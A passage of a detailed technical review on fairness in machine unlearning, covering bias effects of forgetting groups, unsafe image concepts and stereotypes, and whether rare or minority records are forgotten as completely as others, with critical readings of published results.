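Parity is also misleading if a model has stopped answering, because a model that refuses to describe anyone treats groups equally but isn't useful. One comparison method trains the model to say "I don't know" about forgotten people. When this method was applied to Qwen to forget adults with low net worth, the parity gap fell to 0.04 points, the smallest for that group, but accuracy on retained people fell to 16.63%.

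### How completely the models forget

FAUN's forgetting looks weaker when measured by membership inference than by accuracy. A membership inference score of 50 means that answers about forgotten and retained people look equally like training data, and a higher score means that answers about forgotten people look less like it. On right-wing men, Qwen scored 52.05 originally and 65.09 after retraining. FAUN reached 55.13, about a quarter of the way from the original score to the retrained one, while its forget accuracy moved about 70% of the way.

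MIU scored 41.29, so answers about the forgotten people looked more like training data than answers about the people it was meant to remember did. Its low forget accuracy may therefore be partly superficial. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to refuse questions about forgotten people. The models stopped giving the answers, but membership inference suggested that they still had the information.

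The same test casts doubt on FAUN's results on FIUBench, where the forget set isn't skewed. FAUN had the lowest forget accuracy of the approximate methods tested there, 25.09%, but the retrained model's was 7.57%. Orsingher and colleagues describe FAUN's membership score of 54.10 as the best of any unlearning method, but the original model scored 54.60 before any unlearning.

*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in FIUBench. Models fine-tuned on it often fail to learn the invented people's details, which makes it impossible to measure how well they forget those details. Tests with one invented person suggest that this happens because FIUBench has too few questions per person, and too few that name the person instead of only showing a photograph. FAIRGET probably has less of this problem, because it has more questions per person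 and its question templates use names. Before unlearning, Qwen answered 68% to 75% of the questions about the groups it would later forget half of, compared with 56% for the forget set in FIUBench.

However, direct questions can miss knowledge that appears in other ways. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught six models about 60 invented people, then used new questions to test for indirect knowledge. Some questions required the model to identify a person from a record or photograph, and others required it to combine clues about the person's relationships.

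One of the more selective methods changed only the weights most relevant to language. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model than the Qwen used with FAIRGET, it cut accuracy on direct questions about five forgotten people from 98.57% to 44.76%, and kept it at 93.68% for everyone else. But the model could still identify the forgotten people in 49.09% of cases, down from 70.00%. Its accuracy on questions that combined clues was 75.56%, slightly higher than before unlearning. Before it learned about these people, it had scored 24.44% on those questions.

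Another method, R2MU, brought all the scores for forgotten people close to what they were before the model learned about them. It did the same to the scores for people the model was supposed to remember, and the model's accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 100% to 9.09%.

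## Forgetting unsafe content or a biased association

Developers also use unlearning on targets other than groups and people. Companies that run image generators want to remove sexual or violent content, and several research teams have tried to make models forget a bias, such as a link between being a woman and smiling. Removing unsafe content can accidentally disturb the balance between men and women, while successfully forgetting a bias should improve it.

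### Removing unsafe images

*Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, studied Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from written prompts. Some unlearning methods, including SalUn and EraseDiff, removed sexual content but also shifted the gender balance of the people the model generated. Existing biases grew up to sixfold. How serious that is depends on the original bias, because a sixfold increase could mean a rise from 2 points to 12 or from 10 points to 60.

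The paper attributes the increase to the training data used for unlearning, which was machine-generated and biased. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer sexual prompts with pictures of clothed people, and 80% of those pictures show men. The model learns to leave out nudity, but it also gets extra training in drawing men. The proposed fix is to search for a better mix of training pictures with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next mix to try. Removing nudity does not mathematically require more bias, because a model can stop drawing nudity without drawing more men.

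Later work suggests that few researchers check for this problem. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) lists 19 other papers on removing concepts from image generators, and only one of them measured gender or ethnic bias. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that most evaluations focus on whether the content is gone. It studies another side effect of removing nudity, damage to how a generator composes a picture.

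*EMMA* includes a bias test that compares pictures for a neutral prompt, such as "a person", with pictures for "a man" and "a woman". The score is the neutral pictures' average similarity to the pictures of men minus their average similarity to the pictures of women, using CLIP embeddings. If the similarities were 0.80 and 0.79, the score would be 0.01, a slight bias towards men. The ethnicity scores work the same way, with white people as the reference group.

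The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after four methods removed seven kinds of unsafe content, including sexual images, self-harm and hate. The first column gives the share of pictures without the unsafe content when the prompt named it directly.

| Method | Content absent | Towards men | Towards white over Black people | Towards white over Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.1% | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
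| CA | 59.5% | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 80.5% | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| UCE | 62.4% | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 81.4% | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

All four methods raised the gender score, but bias did not increase with more complete removal. CA removed the least and had the highest gender score, while MACE removed the most and had a lower one. The changes are also tiny, and the published results include no margin of error.

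Wei and colleagues' figures show that ESD consistently amplifies gender bias but not ethnic bias, although they write that it amplifies both. ESD's ethnicity scores are at or below the original model's for every type of content they removed. Its gender score rose most, to 0.014, after they removed ordinary objects such as dogs and bicycles, so the method itself probably causes much of the shift.

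A low score can also mean that a generator has stopped responding properly to prompts. If it drew the same figure for "a man" and "a woman", its gender score would be zero. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the FMN method moved the gender score from 0.009 to −0.002 and reduced both ethnicity scores. But it removed hardly any unsafe content, and the generator produced the right picture for 24.3% of prompts for similar but harmless content, down from 73.2%.

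These results neither confirm nor refute the sixfold increase, because the benchmark did not include SalUn or EraseDiff, and it measured how similar pictures were instead of counting men and women.

### When forgetting should reduce the disparity

When CLIP forgot young women, success meant that its accuracy on them fell to zero, which widened the accuracy gap between groups. Forgetting a biased association instead reduces the disparity, because the association causes it.

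Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, and its model adds 10 points to every man's score. Without the bonus, 40% of men and 40% of women would reach 50. The bonus raises another 15% of men to at least 50, so the lender approves 55% of men and 40% of women. If the model forgets the bonus, the parity gap falls from 15 points to zero. Accuracy also improves if the extra men were unlikely to repay.

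Forgetting removes only the part of a disparity that comes from the association. If 50% of men and 40% of women would reach 50 without the bonus, and the bonus again lifts a further 15% of men to 50, forgetting the association narrows the gap from 25 points to 10. A developer who wants full parity would have to close the remaining 10 points another way, which would reduce accuracy as described earlier.

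The model also has to forget the association and nothing more. It might lose the ability to judge anyone, or overshoot and favour women. Deleting records that show the bias is particularly indirect, because the records contain much else the model needs.

### Three image datasets

Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, report that unlearning reduced demographic parity gaps by up to 94.86%, 30.28% and 97.37% on three datasets, with "minimal accuracy loss". They trained a ResNet-18 network on each:

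- **Birds.** The network identifies 200 species from the CUB-200 collection. Some species appear mostly in distant shots, so distance can become a shortcut. The forget set was the distant birds.
- **CIFAR-10.** The team put a red patch on half of the training pictures of birds, which lets a network recognise them by the patch. The forget set was the birds with patches.
- **CelebA.** The network decides whether a person is smiling. Smiling women greatly outnumber smiling men in the training data, and the forget set was apparently the smiling women.

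Only the last dataset has a parity gap between groups of people. The other two compare kinds of picture.

The team compared retraining with four methods that edit the trained network. Gradient ascent was combined with ordinary training on the other pictures. LoRA did the same but trained only small matrices added to the frozen weights. SCRUB compared the network's outputs with those of the retrained network, whereas De Min and colleagues' tests used the original network. FMD used examples with the misleading cue changed or removed, such as a bird without its patch, to estimate which weights carry the bias, then corrected those weights.

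Each percentage is the reduction relative to the original network's gap:

100 × (original gap − new gap) / original gap.

A negative figure means the gap grew. The paper does not give the original gaps, so the improvement in points is unknown. A 95% reduction could take a gap from 40 points to 2 or from 2 points to 0.1.

| Dataset | Method | Reduction in parity gap | Reduction in equalized odds gap | Test accuracy |
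|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | None | n/a | n/a | 78.7% |
| | Retraining | 94.5% | 51.7% | 63.0% |
| | FMD | 94.9% | 46.6% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | n/a | n/a | 85.5% |
| | Retraining | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| | LoRA | 30.3% | 30.3% | 79.0% |
| | SCRUB | 22.1% | 22.1% | 84.7% |
| CelebA | None | n/a | n/a | 94.2% |
| | Retraining | −29.6% | 1.5% | 92.3% |
| | Gradient ascent | 97.4% | 98.1% | 50.9% |
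| | LoRA | −11.8% | 18.8% | 88.3% |
| | SCRUB | 57.6% | −71.1% | 91.0% |

The three headline figures came with accuracy losses of 13.6, 6.5 and 43.3 points, which are not minimal. The CelebA result is the least useful because, after gradient ascent, the network was right about 50.9% of the faces on a yes-or-no question, roughly the same as random guessing. Random guessing would also treat men and women equally. The network seems to have lost most of its ability to recognise smiles, along with the bias.

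No other method improved both fairness measures on CelebA. SCRUB kept accuracy at 91.0% and more than halved the parity gap, but the equalized odds gap grew by 71%. Retraining widened the parity gap by 30%. This could be the effect that Orsingher and colleagues found with right-wing men. If the developer deletes many pictures of smiling women, a network trained on the rest may learn that women smile less.

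The best evidence that unlearning can reduce a bias without much loss of accuracy is SCRUB's result on CIFAR-10, where the gap shrank by 22% and accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. But the bias was artificial and had an obvious visual cue, and more than three quarters of the gap remained.

### A combined score with little weight on accuracy

Aylapuram and colleagues also combine several aims in one score, Co-BUM. It has five parts: utility (accuracy on retained and test images), fairness, forgetting, resistance to membership inference, and speed. The score is a weighted harmonic mean,

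Co-BUM = Σα_i / Σ(α_i / s_i),

where s_i is the score for each part and α_i is its weight. A harmonic mean normally punishes a method for doing badly on any one part. Here, though, utility and fairness have weights of 0.25 each, while the other three parts have weights of 1. If every other part were perfect, halving the utility score from 1 to 0.5 would lower Co-BUM only from 1 to 0.93. With equal weights it would fall to 0.83.

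Gradient ascent on CelebA has the highest Co-BUM score in the study, 0.77, despite being about as accurate as a coin toss. The average score of 0.62 across the three datasets in the paper's summary matches the average for gradient ascent, which includes this result.

The printed formula for forgetting, 1 minus the ratio of the method's forget accuracy to the retrained network's, is also a problem. A method that matched retraining exactly would score zero on this part, which would make the harmonic mean zero. On the first two datasets, every method has a higher forget accuracy than retraining, which makes this part negative. The published scores therefore cannot all come from the formula as printed.

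### Stereotypes in language models

In language models, the association to forget is often a stereotype. A common test is StereoSet, which offers a model different ways to continue a text. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) gives an example about a Hispanic neighbour. The possible continuations are that he doesn't speak English (the stereotype), that he went to college and teaches (its opposite), and that dogs have funny tails (irrelevant). The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. A separate language score checks whether the model gives a relevant continuation a higher probability than the irrelevant one.

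Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, propose a method called BiasUnlearn. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

1. The forgetting term lowers the probability of stereotypes relative to the original model.
2. The retention term trains the model on the opposite continuations.
3. The third term keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's.

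The first two terms push in the same direction, so the bias can reverse. To prevent this, the team adds some anti-stereotypes to the forget set. If the score for one kind of bias, such as gender, falls below 50, the method swaps the forget and retain sets for that kind and continues.

On four models, from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 3 8B, the stereotype score fell from 62.7–67.7 to 49.9–51.7, while the language score dropped by at most 1.4 points. In a test on GPT-2 Large, removing the retention term cut the language score from 93.0 to 57.7, and removing the anti-stereotypes from the forget set lowered the stereotype score to 44.7, a bias in the opposite direction.

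Scores close to 50 are partly a result of the design, since training uses the same measure to decide when to swap the sets and when to stop. According to *MASCRDM* (2026), which reran BiasUnlearn on a newer model, the original method aims to stop when every kind of bias is within two points of 50. Results on CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of sentence pairs, are therefore better evidence. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race, and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion.

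Even a score of exactly 50 does not show that a model is neutral. A model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly rejected it in the other half would also score 50. The score could therefore hide a bias against one ethnic group if the model were also biased in favour of another.

### From stereotypes to decisions about people

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, asked whether forgetting a stereotype makes later decisions fairer. They trained three language models on questions such as "Who are wealthy?". Two terms in the loss lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer ("men") and raised that of the other ("women"). A third penalised the squared difference between the two probabilities, so that the model would not reverse its preference. A fourth kept the model's other answers close to its original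 ones.

For questions about poverty, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama 3.1. The paper's headline figure is a 94.9% reduction in Phi-3, from 0.565 to 0.029. But the probabilities listed for the original Phi-3, 0.709 and 0.291, differ by 0.418, so the reduction is 93%. For wealth, the listed probabilities imply that the difference in Phi-3 grew from 0.012 to 0.144. Gemma 2 went from associating wealth more with women to associating it more with men.

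The team then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk, by feeding their embeddings to a simple classifier or training the models to answer directly. They compared unlearning with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training record with the gender switched. These are the results for predicting employment from Llama 3.1's embeddings.

| Treatment | Parity gap | Accuracy |
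|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 74.7% |
| Augmentation | 8.0 points | 76.3% |
| Unlearning | 7.1 points | 75.1% |
| Both | 1.4 points | 76.6% |

The paper's claim that unlearning improves parity by up to 82% comes from comparing the second and fourth rows, but unlearning alone reduced the gap by 15%. The combination is still impressive because the other two models also ended with gaps of 1.4 and 1.6 points, and accuracy did not fall.

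The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. When Llama 3.1 predicted employment directly, the gap was 5.1 points originally and 5.0 with both treatments. On the Adult income data, unlearning reduced the gap between men and women from 30.2 points to 29.9 with Llama 3.1's embeddings. Men in that dataset are more likely to have high incomes, so much of the gap may remain even if the model fully forgets its association between men and wealth. On a small set of German credit records, when Llama 3.1 made the predictions itself, unlearning increased its parity gap from 5.0 points to 11.8. Results on so few records are noisy, but Arzaghi and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it consistent.

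### Whether other biases get worse

Biases can share features inside a model, so reducing one may change another. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) tested this by training three language models to avoid gender bias and measuring their answers about other attributes, including age, race, religion and disability. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. BiasUnlearn similarly suppresses stereotypes and trains on their opposites, though DPO is not itself an unlearning method.

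The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, parents choose between a man and a woman as a preschool teacher, and the model must say who is good at the job. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version includes the teachers' experience and reviews.

Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But these averages include a decline on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

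| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Training Llama against gender bias also changed its accuracy on ambiguous questions about other attributes. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability, but rose by 11.6 points for race.

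One possible explanation is that the models became more willing to name a person, which improves accuracy when the text contains the answer and reduces it when it does not. Paraschou and colleagues describe the decline as worse fairness, but their accuracy measure cannot show that because it counts every unjustified guess as an error, whether or not the guess follows a stereotype. A model that blamed overweight and slim people equally often would be overconfident without favouring either group.

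The figures for Mistral need another correction, because its accuracy is measured only on answers in the required format, and it gave fewer of those before training than after. If unusable answers count as wrong, its accuracy on physical appearance falls by about 7.6 points instead of 11.0. Llama's decline is the same either way, because all its answers to these questions were usable.

Chand and colleagues found side effects more widely when they applied four techniques to ten language models, targeting one kind of bias at a time. They measured stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. Two of the techniques remove a direction from the model's activations, much as Refusal Vector does in CLIP. The others edit weights or add an instruction to the prompt. Targeting one bias sometimes reduced it, but frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. The evidence on religion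 is limited because the test has only 78 items on it, so each changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

Unlearning could have the same side effects, but the main studies of it were not designed to find them. Arzaghi and colleagues targeted gender and measured only gender. Liu and colleagues reduced four kinds of bias together, so their results don't show how forgetting one affects the others. They acknowledge that race and religion may share features in the model, and that training against one bias also adjusts weights involved in related ones. Their method can correct such side effects during training, but only for the kinds of bias it monitors.

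## Whether minority records are forgotten as completely as others

Unlearning can also be unfair in how completely it forgets. If a model loses every trace of typical records but keeps traces of unusual ones, people in small groups benefit less from their right to deletion. A single score for the whole forget set can hide this. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested language models for the problem. They found that records with rare details leaked at least 20% more than randomly chosen records in most of their comparisons. (This is a different team from the one that built *EMMA*.)

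### Why rare records may be harder to forget

A model learns common patterns from many records at once. Unusual records get less support from the rest of the data, so the model may memorise them individually, according to *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026). Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, give a rough formula for the effect of group size. If a model learns about each group more or less separately, training on a person's record changes the model's score for that person by about

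Δ ≈ c / n_g,

where n_g is the number of records in the person's group and c depends mainly on how well the model fits the record. Other things being equal, a record from a group of 100 affects its own score 100 times as much as a record from a group of 10,000. A membership inference test can detect a larger effect more easily, and an unlearning method has more to undo. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* likewise found that images a network had strongly memorised were usually harder to unlearn.

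Researchers usually choose forget sets at random, which leaves out most rare records. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with about 536,000 emails from Enron, an energy company based in Houston. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. A random forget set of 100 emails will almost never include the Allentown number.

### Planting rare details

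Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size:

- **Random.** Emails with phone numbers, chosen at random.
- **Planted.** The same emails, with each area code changed to the rarest one. Privacy researchers call such planted records canaries.
- **Rare.** Real emails with the least common area codes.

The planted set isolates the effect of the rare detail because nothing else in the emails changes. The random and planted sets also share one model retrained on only the remaining emails.

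The team repeated the experiment with email domains from Enron and with the year of judgment in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which makes three datasets. They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-2 7B. They then applied six kinds of unlearning, limiting each to about as much computation as ten training passes over the forget set. Gradient ascent, SCRUB and random labels (here, random words) work much as they do with images, and NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference. The other two kinds are new here:

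- EUk and CFk, which the paper groups together, change only the last few layers. EUk retrains them from scratch, and CFk continues training them.
- Langevin Unlearning trains further on the retain set and adds random noise to each update. The original training must use noise too.

Three membership inference tests measured the result. One uses the model's error on a text. Another divides that error by the text's compressed size, which adjusts for repetition. Min-K% looks only at the words the model found least likely, in this case the bottom 20%. For each test, the team calculated AUROC, here the probability that a random forgotten text looks more like training data than a random text the model never saw. They defined leakage as

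(AUROC after unlearning − AUROC after retraining) / AUROC after retraining.

A score of zero means that the method's result matches retraining. A positive score suggests incomplete forgetting, and a negative one suggests that the method went further than retraining would, which can also reveal that records were deleted.

The 20% in the main result is a relative increase in the size of this score, ignoring its sign. For example, leakage of 0.160 on the random set and 0.264 on the rare set is an increase of 65%. These percentages become very large when leakage on the random set is close to zero, and one reaches 2,140%. Some also don't follow the stated definition when the sign changes. From −0.014 to 0.038, the size increases by 171%, but the paper reports 371%.

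### Leakage and model quality

The table gives results for GPT-2 and phone numbers, using Min-K%. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words. The perplexity column gives the worst value across the three forget sets.

| Method | Random | Planted | Rare | Increase, random to rare | Perplexity |
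|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 | 75% | 12.72 |
| Random labels | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 73% | 14.86 |
| EUk | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 143% | 23.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 13% | 14.10 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 78% | 13.00 |
| Noisy training, no unlearning | 0.164 | 0.259 | 0.268 | 63% | 13.87 |
| Langevin Unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 | 65% | 13.88 |

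Across all methods and tests on phone numbers, leakage was at least 20% higher for planted or rare records in 38 of 42 comparisons with GPT-2 and 30 of 42 with Llama-2. In the other 12 comparisons with Llama-2, it was lower. Eight of those 12 came from random labels and gradient ascent, which had ruined the model. Random labels raised Llama-2's perplexity from about 9.5 to more than 2,000, and gradient ascent raised it to billions.

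EUk leaks relatively little, but it nearly doubles GPT-2's perplexity. SCRUB preserves the model's quality but leaks about as much as the original model. Wei and colleagues favour Langevin Unlearning as the best balance, and also describe SCRUB as stable.

However, almost all of Langevin Unlearning's advantage comes from the noise in the original training. The unlearning step lowered leakage on the rare set only from 0.268 to 0.264. This fits Triantafillou and colleagues' point that a model trained with differential privacy has barely memorised any single record, so there is almost nothing to undo when one person asks for deletion. But a developer cannot add noise to training that has already happened.

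Noise may also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. When Suleymanov and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, accuracy held up for some groups but fell to near-random levels for others, often the underrepresented ones. Wei and colleagues report perplexity only as an average over all test texts, which would hide such losses.

Random labels and gradient ascent were the most sensitive to the size of the forget set, and changing it could badly damage the model. SCRUB and Langevin Unlearning were much more stable. Gradient ascent's damage also depended on whose records it removed. After two passes over the forget set, GPT-2's perplexity was 16.6 when the set held random emails and 29.3 when it held rare ones.

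Wei and colleagues recommend testing all three kinds of forget set and reporting the highest leakage. The highest score gives a more cautious estimate of risk, but readers need all three to see whether forgetting is unequal.

### How much of the difference is leakage

The AUROC values behind the scores make the result harder to interpret. These are again for GPT-2, phone numbers and Min-K%.

| Model | Random | Planted | Rare |
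|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.471 |
| After SCRUB | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.472 |
| Retrained | 0.457 | 0.409 | 0.309 |

The inequality existed before any unlearning, and SCRUB barely changed it. It comes largely from the retrained model, for which emails with rare area codes are unusual. In the original model, the random and planted sets are almost equally easy to detect.

Dividing by the retrained model's AUROC widens the difference. Without the division, the original model's leakage would be 34% higher instead of 49% for planted emails, and 18% higher instead of 75% for rare ones. The division matters less for Llama-2, where even without it the difference is about twice as large for rare emails as for random ones.

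The AUROC of 0.471 also means that rare emails look slightly less like training data than emails the model never saw. Someone with access only to this model would therefore find rare emails harder to identify as training data than random emails, unless they could estimate how unusual the rare emails would appear under a model not trained on them.

An additional experiment suggests that the score measures more than leakage. The team retrained GPT-2 without the forget set, using only as much computation as the unlearning methods had. This model scored 0.083 on random emails, 0.174 on planted ones and 0.188 on rare ones, although it had not been fine-tuned on any of them. It had also learned less about ordinary Enron emails, with a perplexity of 23.44, which may have made rare emails stand out less. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that traces of deleted records remain.

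Each forget set for GPT-2 contained only 100 records, and the team used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

### From rare area codes to real groups

Wei and colleagues use "minority" for any underrepresented subset of the data, demographic or not. The planted emails show that one rare detail can change the measured leakage, but not how much more a model would leak about an ethnic minority, whose members may share many weaker clues, such as names, places and ways of writing. Protected groups are also not always rare. In the CLIP study, for instance, more than half of the photographs were of young women.

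Studies of real groups make unequal forgetting plausible, but they tested models that had not undergone unlearning. Suleymanov and colleagues divided people in six datasets by race, gender or age and by outcome, and found that membership inference consistently worked better on minority subgroups. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) reports a higher risk of membership inference for racial minorities in a collection of face photographs.

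Other evidence suggests the opposite. For *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some people's biographies ten times as often as others'. They then made the models forget facts such as a person's employer. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both groups, but the models still completed the frequently shown biographies considerably better, by about 20 points in one test. The team found a similar effect with real facts, such as capital cities, in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo.

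The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of rarity. Krishnan and colleagues varied how often the same fact appeared in a model's training data and measured whether it remained after unlearning. Wei and colleagues varied how unusual a record was and compared the outcome with retraining. A well-known member of a small ethnic group could be hard to forget for both reasons, while an obscure member might be easy to forget by Krishnan's measure and hard by Wei's.

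How completely a model forgets can also depend on the language of the question. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed a forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the questions were in Hindi's own script. A developer who tests only in English could miss information that Hindi readers can still retrieve.

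*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that many approximate unlearning methods also increase the risk of leaking information about people whose records stay in the training data. The reweighting that De Min and colleagues proposed might add to this risk for small groups, because it gives each remaining record more influence. Suleymanov and colleagues' analysis suggests that reweighting can also reduce the risk by helping a model fit the group better and so rely less on individual records.

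### What accuracy alone can miss

Forget accuracy is a weak measure of erasure, and weaker still for comparing groups. Suppose a forget set has 95 typical records and 5 rare ones. A retrained model labels 90 of the typical records correctly and none of the rare ones. An unlearned model labels 85 typical records and all 5 rare ones correctly. Both have a forget accuracy of 90%, but the unlearned model has probably not forgotten the rare records.

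Separate accuracy figures for each group would reveal this case, but they also have to be compared with those of a retrained model. After applying one family of unlearning methods, Sun and colleagues could still recover forgotten people's gender in 100% of cases and their nationality in 83%, but their ID numbers in only 31%. They explain that many of the remaining people share the same gender or nationality, so the model can still learn those answers from them. Someone with a common nationality may therefore seem less completely forgotten than someone with a rare one, even if the model remembers neither of them.

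Accuracy and privacy tests can also give conflicting results. *SoK* (2026) found this conflict in experiments on data that their owners had altered to prevent unauthorised training. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found more leakage when forget sets included especially vulnerable records than when researchers chose the sets at random, and concluded that average accuracy was an inadequate measure of leakage.

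In November 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* that models that pass standard forgetting tests could still reveal supposedly forgotten facts under more demanding tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered much of the removed information.

Studies that measure only accuracy, including the CLIP experiment, cannot show that a model has forgotten everyone equally well. To test that, researchers would need to delete records from several real groups, compare how much the model leaks about each group with how much a retrained model leaks, and report the differences before and after unlearning.
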